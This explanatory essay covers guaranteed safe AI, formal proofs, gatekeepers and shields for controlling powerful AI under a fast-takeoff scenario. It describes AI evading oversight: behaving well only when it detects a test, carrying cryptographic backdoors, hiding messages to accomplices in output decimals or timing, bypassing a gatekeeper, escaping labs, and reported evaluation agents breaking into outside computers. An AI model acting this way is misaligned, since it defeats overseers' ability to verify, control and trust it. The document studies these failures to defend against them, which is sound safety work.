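# Formal guarantees and guaranteed safe AI as preparation for a fast takeoff

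## Fast takeoff, formal proof and where the idea came from

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful artificial intelligence with mathematical proof. The proposals would let an AI system act only when a proof, or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, shows that its output meets a written safety requirement. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so it holds in the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Computer scientists have proved properties of programs since 1949, and chip designers have long used automated provers routinely. The newer suggestion is to have such proofs ready before AI capabilities rise too quickly for anyone to learn from accidents.

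In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months, which leaves institutions and researchers no time to adapt. In a slow takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades. Nobody has seen either yet, and the likelihood of a fast one is disputed.

In a one-shot setting, the first serious failure cannot be undone, so a safety method has to work the first time it matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, collects historical cases in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In November 1982, engineers on Earth sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update mistakenly overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates NASA relied on to correct mistakes.

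How fast a disaster unfolds is a separate question from whether people can repair the damage. Yudkowsky's account of the fall of France in 1940 shows how speed and irreversibility can combine. French commanders estimated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed gradually, one battalion after another, but faster than the French could respond, and France had no second chance. Likewise, a fast takeoff would be dangerous if it did damage faster than people could repair it, even if it wasn't instantaneous.

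Ordinary safety work relies on repairing faults after they are found. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), testers currently look for concrete cases in which a model behaves unsafely, and the developer then corrects the fault or halts the model's training or release.

### Proving something about a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a modelled system has a stated property in every case the model allows. A very small program is enough to show how this works. It computes the factorial of a whole number n, written n!, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n (0! counts as 1), and it uses nothing but addition:

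```
r = 0
u = 1
while r < n:
    t = u
    repeat r times: u = u + t
    r = r + 1
return u
```

The program is a simplified form of one that Alan Turing analysed in 1949. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre rewrote the original program and proved it correct with a verification tool called Why3.

The property to prove is that for every whole number n from 0 upwards, the program stops and returns n!. The model of the machine consists of three assumptions: variables can hold whole numbers of any size, addition is exact, and instructions run in the order written.

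The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of its loop. Here the invariant is that r lies between 0 and n, and that u = r!. It holds at the start, when r = 0 and u = 1. Suppose it holds at the top of the loop and r is smaller than n. The inner line adds r more copies of r! to the one already in u, giving (r + 1) × r!, which is (r + 1)!. Then r goes up by one, so u = r! again. The loop ends only when r is no longer smaller than n. Since r never exceeds n, at that point r = n and u = n!. The loop must end because n − r is a whole number that drops by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

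Testing the program with n = 5 and getting 120 shows only that it works for 5. A thousand such tests would still leave infinitely many inputs untried, while the argument above covers them all in a few lines. This difference matters in practice for AI models, which have far too many possible inputs to test each one. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, and that users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

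The proof is still limited by its model, which sets no maximum size for whole numbers. In *A large routine*, Wiedijk gives Turing's program in C, where whole numbers do have a maximum, which is 2,147,483,647 on the common 32-bit setting. The program can hold 12!, which is 479,001,600, but not 13!, which is 6,227,020,800. So for n = 13 the real machine cannot return the right answer, even though the theorem is correct. If the model included the size limit, the property could be proved only for n up to 12.

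A reader can check this proof by eye, but proofs about large programs are too long and tedious for that. Verification therefore relies on a proof checker, a small program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms, line by line, that each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of rules. Finding a proof can require an enormous search, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a 300-line Python checker for a system called Metamath, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

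The proof's author therefore need not be trustworthy. A careless student, a rival company or an AI system with hostile aims may submit a proof, and a faulty step will fail the check whoever wrote it. People still have to examine the checker, the statement of the theorem and the model behind it. A proof certificate is the record that such a checker can verify.

Mathematicians and programmers mostly use proof checkers inside proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle, Coq and Metamath. In this software they write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and get automatic help with the routine steps. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, by 2023 Lean had over 100,000 theorems that people had proved and the machine had checked. Lean's checker, called its kernel, is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem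 about whole numbers. A notice on the security site Openwall (2026) warned that anyone who relies on Lean proofs for safety certification would have to recheck the affected ones with a repaired kernel. Checkers are kept small because a small program is easier to get right than a large one, but people still have to establish that the checker is correct.

### From Turing's factorial to a proposal about AI

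Turing presented his factorial program on 24 June 1949, at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the catalogue entry for the paper, the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. The paper is three pages long. As Wiedijk observes, it already contains the main ideas of program verification as people still practise it: an invariant to show that the answer is right, and a steadily falling quantity to show that the program stops. Tony Hoare developed a logic for such arguments in 1969. (Turing's paper on checking went to print with several transcription errors, and a corrected version appeared only in 1984.)

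De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) wrote in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, and that formal deduction has little to do with it. Colleagues listen to the proof, retell it in their own words and use the result elsewhere, and in doing so they find the mistakes. This can take years. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Program verifications, they argued, are so long and tedious that nobody wants to read them, so they never go through this process and cannot earn anyone's confidence. Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year, later granted that the paper made some excellent observations, but complained that it compared sensible engineering without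 verification to a version of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification believed in.

Proof checkers have since weakened half of the objection. If a machine goes through every step, readers can concentrate on the checker, a short program that has been tested on thousands of proofs. De Millo and colleagues open with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness is the same as a vague intuitive feeling for it. A checker can't show this, so the other half of the objection stands. The difference between what someone formally specified and what people meant, called the specification gap, is small for a factorial and may be very large for a word such as "harm".

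In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer began a second dispute by arguing that a proof can settle questions about an abstract algorithm, but that how a physical computer will behave is an empirical matter. The case of 13! is a mild example. Defenders of verification can reply that a proof from explicit assumptions at least lets engineers see what they need to ensure about the hardware. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI take roughly this position about the world at large.

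Verification remained rare in the meantime because it took so much work. People have verified a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". Their September 2023 paper rests on the expectation that AI will remove this obstacle. They cite language models that proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, and expect the trend to extend to proofs about software.

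Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher who had advocated provably safe technology for a decade. In their scheme, AI systems discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code, and attach a proof that the code meets requirements that people have set. George Necula had proposed such proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis, but for much more modest properties. Tegmark and Omohundro extend it to everything dangerous. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would run only code that has a valid proof. AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. They argue that no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes.

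Two months later the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Ben Goldhaber recounts that several senior researchers, including Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and David "davidad" Dalrymple, realised there how far their separate agendas had converged. The result was *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 17-author position paper that came out in May 2024 and gave this family of approaches its name. The approaches share a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which establishes that the specification holds relative to the model. Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. His version of the idea became ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and the agency has since changed the programme's direction.

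*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, July 2024) makes the clearest link between formal guarantees and a fast takeoff. It starts from a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI a year or two later. Goldhaber and Omohundro observe that society tends to respond to a threat only after it has done harm, so they recommend preparing specifications and designs now that much stronger AI tools can later turn into verified systems. But their scenario includes a warning shot, such as an AI-powered attack that brings down a power grid and creates sudden demand for secure infrastructure. A society that can respond to such an attack has survived its first serious failure, so it was not in a one-shot setting, at least not yet. This kind of preparation could help even if the one-shot premise is false.

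### What the proposal does not claim

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted in training and that nobody can read like a program. Most advocates do not propose to prove theorems about the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy verification, and expect that the verified systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the AI and allow it to remain uninterpretable, because a proof about its output is sufficient. For example, if a model produces a schedule for a power grid, the proof needs to cover only the schedule.

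Many papers do prove properties of neural networks themselves, though usually narrow ones, and some researchers hope to extract readable code from a trained network and verify the code. The proposal doesn't require either approach.

Most advocates do not promise an AI with good values. A proof that a schedule keeps every power line below its rated load does not show why the AI chose that schedule. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the specification covers the harms that matter and whether the world model represents the grid accurately, not on the AI's intentions. This appeals to people who doubt that anyone can reliably detect or correct an AI's aims.

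Advocates differ in how much they claim for formal guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro subtitled their paper "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The position paper is more cautious and recommends continuing testing and other methods alongside formal guarantees. In the interview, Goldhaber spoke of quantified assurances for a narrow area such as power infrastructure, where one might show that the chance of leaving the permitted range is one in a million.

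One researcher who had declined the organisers' invitation to be a co-author still objected. He wrote in a comment under Goldhaber and Omohundro's text that none of the approaches actually guarantees safety, although he supported the research as one part of a broader effort. In his view, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine. He suggested that readers who disagreed try to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of scientists who study how to prevent them.

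## The argument that a one-shot setting calls for proofs

The argument from a fast takeoff to formal guarantees has seven premises:

1. The first serious failure of a very powerful AI system may leave no second try.
2. Tests cannot give enough confidence about situations and capabilities that nobody has seen yet.
3. A proof covers every case its model allows, and people can check it without trusting its author.
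4. The model of the world can be sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can really happen.
5. The safety specification can capture the harms that matter.
6. All of this can be ready in time.
7. Some law, agreement or technical control will hold developers to it.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, ordinary testing is not enough. Premises 3 to 5 add that a proof would be enough. Premises 6 and 7 add that the proof will exist when people need it and that developers will use it. The first two premises could be true even if proof were no better than testing, in which case it might be best not to build the system at all.

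### Whether there would be a second try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties he lists in alignment, the task of giving an AI aims that people can live with, would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His example of what retries achieve comes from neural networks, which apply a simple mathematical function at each unit. Researchers used a fragile function called the sigmoid for decades before they found that a much simpler one, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, works far better. With only one try at alignment, he argues, people will have to rely on fragile early methods comparable to the sigmoid.

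*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the core of the argument from the online supplement to that book, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Developers have to align an AI before it can kill them or resist correction, and the alignment has to hold once it can. All their experiments take place before that point. A weak system may behave well only because bad behavior would not succeed.

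In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer probe to show how new conditions can cause a failure even when the science is well understood. NASA launched the $813 million probe in 1992 and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the chemistry and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth would have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

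Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that irreversibility alone is not alarming. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the drinker could not learn from a fatal poisoning, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Premise 1 therefore supports a demand for proof only if failure is also reasonably likely. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising in similar, lower-stakes conditions, as they did for the moon landing.

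Whether a critical try comes depends partly on how power is distributed. Carlsmith ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to disempower all of humanity. He thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from gaining this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough. Stopping a group of AIs that work together is harder, since defence against one AI will probably depend on others. AIs could also seize power separately. If one escapes from a laboratory and another escapes six months later, people have time to recover in between, but they may not if the gap is a few days. A fast takeoff leaves less time between failures and makes it more likely that one system gets far ahead.

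The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, rejects the idea of a single decisive moment. He expects AI to improve unevenly, so that people will recognise human-level AI only in retrospect, as they do recessions. If future systems are largely scaled-up versions of present ones, what developers learn now will carry over. He also argues that the damage a hostile AI can do depends on its strength relative to everyone else's. North Korea, for example, is poor and isolated today, though its present arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago. Still, Barak does not think AI developers have the fifty years that aviation took to cut its deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold.

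Some of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky means. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has complained that he moves from "developers must get the first critical try right" to "developers can learn nothing before it". Another researcher, Sam Marks, expects AI systems to attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to practise. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply, in the comments under *Irretrievability*, that he has only ever denied that people will learn enough. On that reading, both sides value experiments but disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still apply to strong ones, which stories about space probes cannot settle.

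In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents in their evaluations had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Both companies investigated, published accounts and paused some of their training or testing while they tightened controls. This is some evidence that serious failures can come to light before a catastrophe and that developers can act on them, much as Christiano and Barak would expect.

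The same events are less reassuring if AI advances faster. OpenAI says it took about a week to work out that its agents had probably carried out one of the attacks, and by then the victim had already made the attack public. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered evaluations going back to April. In September, after strengthening its safeguards, OpenAI reported that another agent had got round a restriction during training. If a full cycle of failure, discovery and repair takes six weeks, a ten-year rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond it would allow more than eighty cycles, a two-month rise would allow one, and a one-week rise would allow none. The incidents also involved systems that could not do irreversible damage on a vast scale, so they all came before any critical try. They make it hard to claim that no warning will come, but they do not show that people would have time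 to act on one.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose an AI system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets in use, and testers draw n situations independently from the same source. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, testers who see no failures can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a failure support an upper bound of one in a hundred on p, and three million support a bound of one in a million. If one trial fails, testers need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the one-in-a-million bound.

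Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. They write that its failure rate is then probably less than one in a million miles. This is correct, but the record supports it with only 63% confidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is three failures per million miles.

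The calculation also assumes that conditions in use match those in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them. Suppose testers have three million clean trials, but 1% of the situations in use are of a kind that never came up in testing. The trials provide no information about that 1%, and the system might fail every time in those situations. The bound rises from one in a million to slightly over one in a hundred, and more tests under the old conditions cannot bring it below one in a hundred.

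Under a milder change, where every situation is at most a hundred times as common in use as it was in testing, the bound grows by at most a factor of a hundred, to one in ten thousand, and a hundred times as many trials would restore it. Knowing how use will differ from testing matters most, and testers may not know this for a system with capabilities that no earlier system had.

An AI that can tell a test from real use causes a worse problem. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and mistakes a test for real use once in a thousand trials. Only about 3,000 of the three million trials then show how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use is one in a thousand. If it never makes that mistake, three million clean trials are compatible with any failure rate in use, even 100%. Testers will rarely know how often the AI makes this mistake, so they usually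 cannot calculate the bound.

Another example in the position paper is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. An attacker can make the trigger as hard to find as a cryptographic key. If it is a random string of 128 bits, testers who had tried a trillion strings every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it. The rule of three is still correct, since the model almost never fails on random inputs, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. The example applies to systems that face attackers, and shows that testing from the outside cannot exclude the worst case. It does not show that such backdoors are common, since somebody has to plant one.

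The paper's comparison with bridges fits less well. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the case for theory, but engineers developed it with many collapsed bridges to learn from, which a one-shot setting would not allow. Modern bridge design also relies on calculation, tested materials and wide safety margins rather than machine-checked proofs.

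Testing can establish more when people combine it with knowledge of how a system works. If two safeguards fail independently, each at most once in a thousand cases, both fail together at most once in a million. Testers need 3,000 clean trials to support the bound for each safeguard, so 6,000 trials can support roughly the same joint bound as three million trials of the two together (with somewhat lower confidence, since both bounds have to hold). This saving depends entirely on independence. Two AI monitors that learned from similar data may miss the same attack, and testers would need something like three million trials to rule this out by testing alone. They need a theory of the system to justify assuming independence, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues expect strong guarantees to need an explicit model.

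### What a proof adds

As the factorial program illustrated, premise 3 is true, leaving aside faults in the checker. But it does not by itself show that a proof is sufficient for safety or that a system without one is unsafe, though people sometimes draw these conclusions from it.

A proof is sufficient only if premises 4 and 5 are also true, because an AI could still do harm through anything the model or specification leaves out.

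The claim that proof is necessary comes from Tegmark and Omohundro. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

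If a finite system with an exact description has a given safety property, a proof of that property exists. Engineers could in principle list every state the system can reach and check each one. The list would prove the property if no state violated it, and disprove it otherwise. But the list may be far too long for anyone to write down. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safe system may therefore have a proof that nobody will ever find, so failing to find one does not show that none exists.

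Some violations in a model also do not matter in practice. For example, it cannot be proved that nobody without the key can read an encrypted file, because an attacker might guess the key. The file is still secure if guessing would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers instead prove weaker statements about how much work an attack requires, and most of those proofs assume, without proof, that certain mathematical problems are hard.

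Omohundro later put the point more carefully in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He and Tegmark claim that if a system guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of this exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical. They do not claim that formal methods can guarantee every property one might want.

The remaining claim, that a complex system without a proof is *probably* unsafe, depends on experience rather than on Gödel. Complex software nearly always has flaws, and an intelligent opponent will look for them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention the flaws that people keep finding in basic components such as SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The argument is strong for complex systems under skilled attack, but weaker for simple systems that nobody has a reason to attack.

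People can also be confident without a proof. A commenter under *Why theorems?*, a defence of using theorems in AI safety, wrote that they would be comfortable turning on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. Few statements about an AI's behaviour are supported by evidence that good.

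Other objections concern what a checker can decide. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Guaranteed safe AI can avoid this result by giving up completeness. The checker does not have to decide every case if it can refuse any output without a valid proof. It will then refuse some safe outputs too, and the system will be of little use if that happens often.

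### The single try moves to the assumptions

The main objection to the argument is that even with a proof, there is still only one try. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher with a background in software testing, told advocates of guaranteed safe AI in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that they had not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong.

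In a one-shot setting, some of the assumptions behind a proof would be tested in the real world for the first time when the powerful system is. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal. A proof checker would have accepted a calculation that followed correctly from that assumption.

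The objection can be stated in terms of probability. If a proof shows that a system is safe whenever X is true, then the system is at least as likely to be safe as X is to be true. The proof helps only if people can be more confident of X than they already were of the system's safety. In practice X is a long list of assumptions. If there are fifty, all independent and each 99% likely, the probability that they are all true is about 61%. The system might still be safe if one of them were false, so the probability that it is safe is at least 61%, which is low for a guarantee.

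Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that in this one they are at least written down. Regulators and other outsiders can then inspect and dispute them. That helps if somebody acts on what they find. A commenter under *Irretrievability* claims, without giving a source, that two people had separately calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive and told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control system did not display the value they needed to watch.

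Engineers can also weaken an assumption so that it is more likely to be true. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. Such a prediction can be correct without being precise. But fewer things can be proved with a looser model, because a proof has to cover everything the model allows.

Many of the assumptions are about the world rather than the AI, so people can test them beforehand without a powerful AI. For example, a power line overheats at the same current whether a human or an AI wrote the schedule. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* similarly points out that the first critical try need not be the first attempt at a provable method. But a more capable AI may take the grid into states that no operator has tried, where past measurements are a poor guide. If it searches hard for plans that look good in the model, it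 will also tend to find the places where the model is too optimistic.

Ammann's other safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model while the system operates and switches control to a simpler backup when they disagree. This could make some otherwise fatal errors recoverable, provided the disagreement appears before the damage does and the backup still works. But a failure caught in time leaves a second try, so monitoring helps most where premise 1 is least true. Safety has to depend more on a proof where failures come without warning.

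Ammann limits the claim to AI systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might act through effects that the world model leaves out because nobody knows of them. If AI passed through this range within weeks, as it might in a fast takeoff, the guarantees would cover only those weeks.

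Yudkowsky does not conclude from the one-shot premise that proofs are the answer. A reader's comment under *Irretrievability* quotes him as writing that proving AI safe is "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle", although he sees other uses for mathematics. If he is right, no theorem would amount to safety, even one that was easy to prove. His account of the Mars Observer also gives a reason to doubt proofs. He uses it partly to explain why statistical guarantees fail when conditions change, and a proof does not rely on a sample in that way. But engineers would build a world model from the same physics and chemistry that failed to predict the leak.

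Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, takes an intermediate view in which verification comes late in a longer process. Researchers start with theoretical models that rest on broad assumptions, such as that people are approximately rational, and combine them with experiments to get models that describe real systems. Engineers then design a system while tracking how the models differ from reality, and make sure that the differences stay small or do not matter. Next they run many kinds of tests, including formal verification, arranged so that each test is safe even if the system has bugs, given what earlier tests have established. At every stage people may find reasons to revise an earlier one. Kosoy accepts that a theory is only as good as its assumptions, but thinks that it puts engineers in a much better position than guesswork does.

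Under this scheme, an error in one assumption is not necessarily fatal, because a later test may expose it. But revising an earlier stage takes time, which a fast takeoff would not allow. Researchers would have to do most of this work beforehand on weaker systems, so Kosoy's approach also depends on how much of what they learn still applies to much stronger ones.

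## How a guaranteed safe AI system would work

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The system includes the hardware and other software around the AI. The guarantee has to meet three criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after people have deliberated about it together.
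2. The verifier provides a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.
3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it is a sound over-approximation, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly more.

An appendix to the paper defines these parts mathematically. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, given everything the AI has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because people may not know the right probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty. The set can then contain every distribution they can't rule out. The specification ψ assigns a number between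 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, for example the highest probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range people have declared acceptable.

The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a proof can only relate the AI's outputs to its inputs. For example, it could show that a command to a valve is always between 0 and 6, but not that the water stays in the tank. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, gives a sample specification about consequences. It requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI's control harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

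### The gatekeeper

Before the AI does any work, people need a world model and a specification. In Dalrymple's plan, AI assistants of roughly human ability draft both from scientific papers, data and conversations with experts, and human auditors review every change. The AI that does the work may be far more capable than any person. It proposes an action or a program, together with a proof certificate. The checker confirms that the proof is valid and that its conclusion is the required statement about this output, this model and this specification. The gatekeeper lets the output take effect only if the certificate passes. If it fails, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample that the AI can use in its next attempt.

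The gatekeeper must be the AI's only route to the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with older proposals for "boxing" an AI, which limit the channels through which it can act, for example by only letting it answer questions. In their scheme, the main restriction is the proof requirement. But they don't specify how engineers would stop an AI from going around the gatekeeper, so some kind of box is still necessary.

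Nothing in this procedure makes developers adopt it. ARIA originally hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the plan, Ammann judges that a timely consensus has become less likely.

### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose an AI controls the outlet of a water tank. In each step, between 2 and 5 units of water flow in, and the AI chooses an outflow u between 0 and 6. If the level is x at the start of a step and the inflow is w, the next level is x + w − u. These rules are the world model. The specification is that the level must never exceed 90. The world model gives no probabilities for the inflow, so a proof that the AI meets the specification has to work for every inflow between 2 and 5.

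The gatekeeper accepts u only if x + 5 − u is at most 90. Otherwise, it sets the outflow to 5. For example, at a level of 88 it refuses an outflow of 1, because the level could rise to 92. It accepts an outflow of 3, which will leave the level between 87 and 90. At a level of 85 or below, it accepts any outflow.

The proof is by induction, with the invariant that the level is at most 90 at the start of each step. Assume this is true at the beginning, and take any step that starts at a level x of at most 90. If the gatekeeper accepts u, the next level is x + w − u. Since w is at most 5, this is no more than x + 5 − u, which is at most 90. If the gatekeeper refuses, the next level is x + w − 5, which is no more than x. In both cases the next step starts at 90 or below, so every later step does too.

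The proof does not depend on the AI's aims, intelligence or training. Even if the AI tried to flood the building, the gatekeeper would block every outflow that could make the tank overflow. The proof assumes that the inflow stays between 2 and 5, that the gauge is accurate, that the valve releases the approved amount, and that the AI cannot tamper with the inflow, gauge, valve or gatekeeper.

The default outflow matters as much as the refusal, because if the gatekeeper closed the outlet whenever it refused a proposal, a tank at 88 could reach 93 in one step.

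The specification also allows the AI to drain the tank. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a lower limit, in which a water tank should never fall below one litre. If the level here must not fall below 10, the gatekeeper also has to check that x + 2 − u is at least 10. An outflow of 5 then no longer works as the default at every level, because it could take the level from 10 to 7. A default outflow of 5 above level 50, and 2 at or below it, satisfies both limits.

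In this example the gatekeeper can do the sum itself, so the AI doesn't need to supply a proof. A certificate becomes useful when the AI submits a program to run the valve unattended. Suppose the program sets the outflow to 5 whenever the level is above 85 and closes the outlet otherwise. The certificate can show that the tank cannot overflow by using the same invariant and two cases. If the level is 85 or below, it rises by at most 5, so it stays within 90. If the level is above 85, it cannot rise. The checker confirms both cases once, and the program can then run without further approval. If the AI had chosen a threshold of 86, the check would fail, and the checker could return the counterexample of a tank at 86 with an inflow of 5, which ends at 91.

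A gatekeeper still leaves the AI some freedom. At level 60, the AI may choose any outflow from 0 to 6, and it could hide a message to an accomplice in the decimal places. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. A commenter on the post points out that the time or energy the AI uses could carry information too. For the tank, where many outflows are equally good, people would have to add rules to the specification until only one outflow met it.

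Filters of this kind already exist and are called shields. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield in advance from a safety specification and a coarse, conservative model of the environment. One version gives a learning AI a list of safe actions, and another replaces any unsafe action the AI chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds the model automatically and masks unsafe actions during training. It demonstrates the software in small grid worlds, one with a slippery path beside lava and one with an adversary that tries to catch the AI. The model can be exact in these worlds because they are computer programs, but nobody has a program that exactly reproduces a real power grid or laboratory.

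### Keeping a way back

Looking one step ahead is enough for the tank because the outlet can open to 5 immediately. Suppose instead that the valve can change the outflow by at most 1 per step. The level is 80, the outlet is closed, and the AI proposes to leave it closed. The simple rule accepts this, since the level cannot exceed 85 after one step. But if the inflow stays at 5 and the valve then opens as fast as it can, the level goes from 85 to 89 and then to 92. By the time the rule refuses an outflow, the valve can no longer reach a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues give the similar example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

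The gatekeeper can instead check whether a backup controller could still keep the level within the limit after the AI's action. Suppose the backup opens the valve by 1 in each step until the outflow is 5. Starting from 80 with a closed outlet, the highest possible levels are then 84, 87, 89, 90 and 90. The backup can keep the level within the limit if it starts now, but not if it starts one step later, so the gatekeeper must reject the proposal to wait. Under this design, the advanced controller only has to keep the system recoverable, that is, in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.

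Engineers call this a Simplex architecture, and it usually relies on a backup that they have verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a single predefined manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do without a verified backup. A decision module stores a sequence of commands it has already shown to be safe indefinitely. For the slow valve, this could be outflows of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with the last repeated forever. At each step the advanced controller proposes a command, and the backup controller adds further commands to complete the sequence. If the decision module can show that the new sequence is safe under every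 disturbance the model allows, it stores that sequence and carries out the first command, which is the advanced controller's. If it cannot show this, or runs out of time, it carries out the next command from the old sequence.

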